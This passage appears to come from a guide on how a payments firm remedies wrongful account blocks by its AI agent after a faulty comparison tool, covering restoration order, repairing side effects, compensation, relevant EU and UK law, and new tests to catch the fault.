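Because the payments firm traced the fault to its new payment-comparison tool, it can search the action records for every action that relied on that version, from the Monday of the update until the agent stopped. Searching only the appeals would miss most of the damage.

The search should cover held payments as well as blocks. For example, the agent might have held payments by 25 high-value customers whom it never blocked, because the same comparison made their payments look too large. Those customers may have missed suppliers' deadlines and never learned why. The search also has to include actions by employees who relied on the faulty tool's figures, such as an account limit that somebody set by hand.

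The firm has already reviewed all 12 high-value blocks, so it can restore ten customers at once. It also knows of three ordinary customers who won their appeals that week. If one employee needs 20 minutes for each of the 13, the last will wait more than four hours, and the order starts to matter. The firm might begin with these customers:

| Invented customer | Yearly revenue for the firm | What the block prevents | Order |
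|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | 50,000 | Wages for 60 employees, due today | 1 |
| Decorator with no other account | 500 | Rent, due tomorrow | 2 |
| Wine importer | 50,000 | A supplier's invoice, due on Friday | 3 |
| Software company with accounts at three banks | 50,000 | Nothing urgent | 4 |

If the firm restored customers in order of revenue alone, the decorator would come last. The firm would save its richest customers a few minutes and might cause someone with no other account to miss a rent payment. Revenue can reasonably decide the order among customers whose deadlines and alternatives are similar. If hundreds of customers are waiting, the firm can first lift the restrictions that employees can check quickly, so that simple cases don't wait behind difficult ones.

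A restored customer also needs protection from being blocked again. agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025) describes how Google suspended SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites, in 2024 and again on two successive Fridays in 2025, each time without notice. For 90 days after restoring a customer, the payments firm could require a person to approve any new block.

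### Undoing the effects of a block

Lifting a block reopens the account but doesn't repair the harm the block caused elsewhere. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026), YouTube creator Ed Andersen says that a frozen Google payments account also cut off his advertising income, and that he spent weeks on support cases before he regained access to both. This is one user's claim, but a payments firm's systems are linked in similar ways.

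For each restored customer, an employee at the firm could check the following:

| Effect of the block | How to repair it |
|---|---|
| Outgoing payments failed | Ask the customer which ones to send again |
| Incoming payments went back to the sender | Tell the customer who paid, so that they can ask for the money again |
| Regular payments stopped | Restart them and confirm the next date |
| The firm sent a fraud warning to banks or a shared database | Withdraw the warning and ask each recipient to confirm the correction |
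| The block counts as a sign of risk in the firm's own systems | Mark it as wrongful wherever a score, rule or agent uses it |
| The firm also restricted linked accounts | Review and restore each one |

Automatically resending all the failed payments would be a mistake, because the wine importer may already have paid its supplier from another bank. During a Google Cloud outage that disrupted UK banks in October 2026, Monica Eaton, head of Chargebacks911, warned in Cybernews' *Google Cloud outage LIVE* (2026) that people who think a payment has failed may pay twice. The same could happen here if the firm and the customer both retry the same payment.

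A shared fraud warning can harm a customer for longer than the block does. If the firm told two banks that an importer was a suspected fraudster, they may still refuse the importer's payments after the firm has restored the account. The firm's own agent may find the old block in the customer's history and treat it as evidence for a new one. The firm should therefore send a withdrawal to everyone who received the warning, and use the same customer identifier in both messages.

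The firm should count a customer as restored only when a payment has gone through. If it measured only until it lifted the block, its time to restore would look as good as Google's seven minutes, no matter how much longer the customer waited for a payment to go through.

### Explanation and compensation

The firm should contact all affected customers, including those who never complained. A useful message to the hotel group gives the times the block began and ended, explains that a faulty comparison made normal payments look suspicious, describes what the firm has repaired, and names the employee who will deal with any remaining problem. The customer may also need a letter to show staff or suppliers, confirming that the delay was the payments firm's fault. Both should leave out the agent's stated reason for the block, because the investigation found a more accurate one.

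The firm can refund fees and pay interest on delayed money without a claim from the customer, since it can calculate both. For larger losses, such as a cancelled delivery, it can ask for an invoice. A firm that waits for claims may hear from very few of the people it harmed. By April 2026, for example, HMRC had compensated a tiny fraction of the eligible claimants whose Child Benefit it had suspended, though some of them may have lost nothing.

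Spending 1,000 on repair and compensation for the hotel group pays off if it reduces the firm's expected loss of 15,000 by more than 1,000. Spending the same sum on the decorator would never pay off, because that block costs the firm only 150. If the firm based compensation on its own losses, the person with the least money would get the least help, so it should base compensation on what the customer lost.

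### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A block on the decorator's only account would probably count as significant. The wine importer doesn't have these rights because it is a company, and the GDPR protects only natural persons.

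Article 22 of the GDPR may apply even if an employee makes the final decision. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. By similar reasoning, an agent's recommendation to block a customer could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it, though the ruling was about credit scores and not account blocks.

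The European Commission proposed a revision of Article 22 in November 2025, so a firm should check which text applies on the date of a block. In February 2026, the UK replaced its own version with rules that permit more automated decisions. Firms must still give anyone affected by a significant automated decision information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

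EU platform rules also protect companies. Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 requires an online platform that suspends a business user to give its reasons, including the specific facts, by the time the suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its whole service to that user. These duties would apply to a marketplace that suspended the florist's shop, but probably not to the invented firm, because the regulation excludes online payment services. The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to repeal this regulation, with a transition period for some provisions, so its current status needs checking too.

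UK law distinguishes between closing a payment account and stopping its use. For contracts of indefinite length made since 28 April 2026, a payment provider that closes an account must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime. Earlier contracts generally require two months' notice. If a provider only stops the use of a card or other payment instrument, regulation 71 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 requires it to give its reasons beforehand, or immediately afterwards if that isn't possible. It can withhold them if giving them would compromise reasonable security measures or be unlawful. It must let the customer use the instrument again as soon as practicable once the reasons for stopping it no longer apply.

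The law sometimes forbids a firm from explaining a block to the customer. Under section 333A of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee of a regulated firm can commit an offence by revealing that somebody has reported a suspicion of money laundering, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. EU anti-money-laundering law has a similar ban. The payments firm should therefore keep such reports where the agent that writes to customers can't read them. Before the firm restores an account or explains a block, a trained employee should check whether a report exists and whether the firm may release the money. If there is no report and no other legal bar, the firm can tell the hotel group exactly what went wrong.

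### Turning the fault into a test

Within two weeks, while people still remember the details, the firm should review how the fault got through. Besides replacing the faulty tool, the firm has to close the gaps around it, because each gap would let a different fault through.

| Gap | Change | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without large companies | Add the 12 cases: a new version must leave ten customers alone and block two | Developer of the agent |
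| Reviewers saw the faulty comparison | Take their figures from the payment system | Manager of account reviews |
| Blocks continued after the alarm | Suspend high-value blocks automatically when the cumulative-sum alarm goes off | Head of operations |
| The parallel run was too late to prevent harm | Run every new version beside the old one for a week before it may act | Developer of the agent |

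On the earlier figures, a false alarm will trigger the automatic suspension about 0.8 times a year. Each time, a few high-value cases will stay on hold until a manager has looked at them, which is minor compared with 62,500.

The firm should vary the amounts, dates and types of business in the 12 cases and hide some of the variants from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the agent just to pass the tests.

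The firm can check the changes by releasing the faulty tool again in a test copy of its systems and running the same week's cases. The new tests should stop the release. The firm then turns those tests off and lets the faulty version run, to see whether the alarm suspends the blocks on Thursday and whether reviewers with correct figures reject the mistaken blocks.
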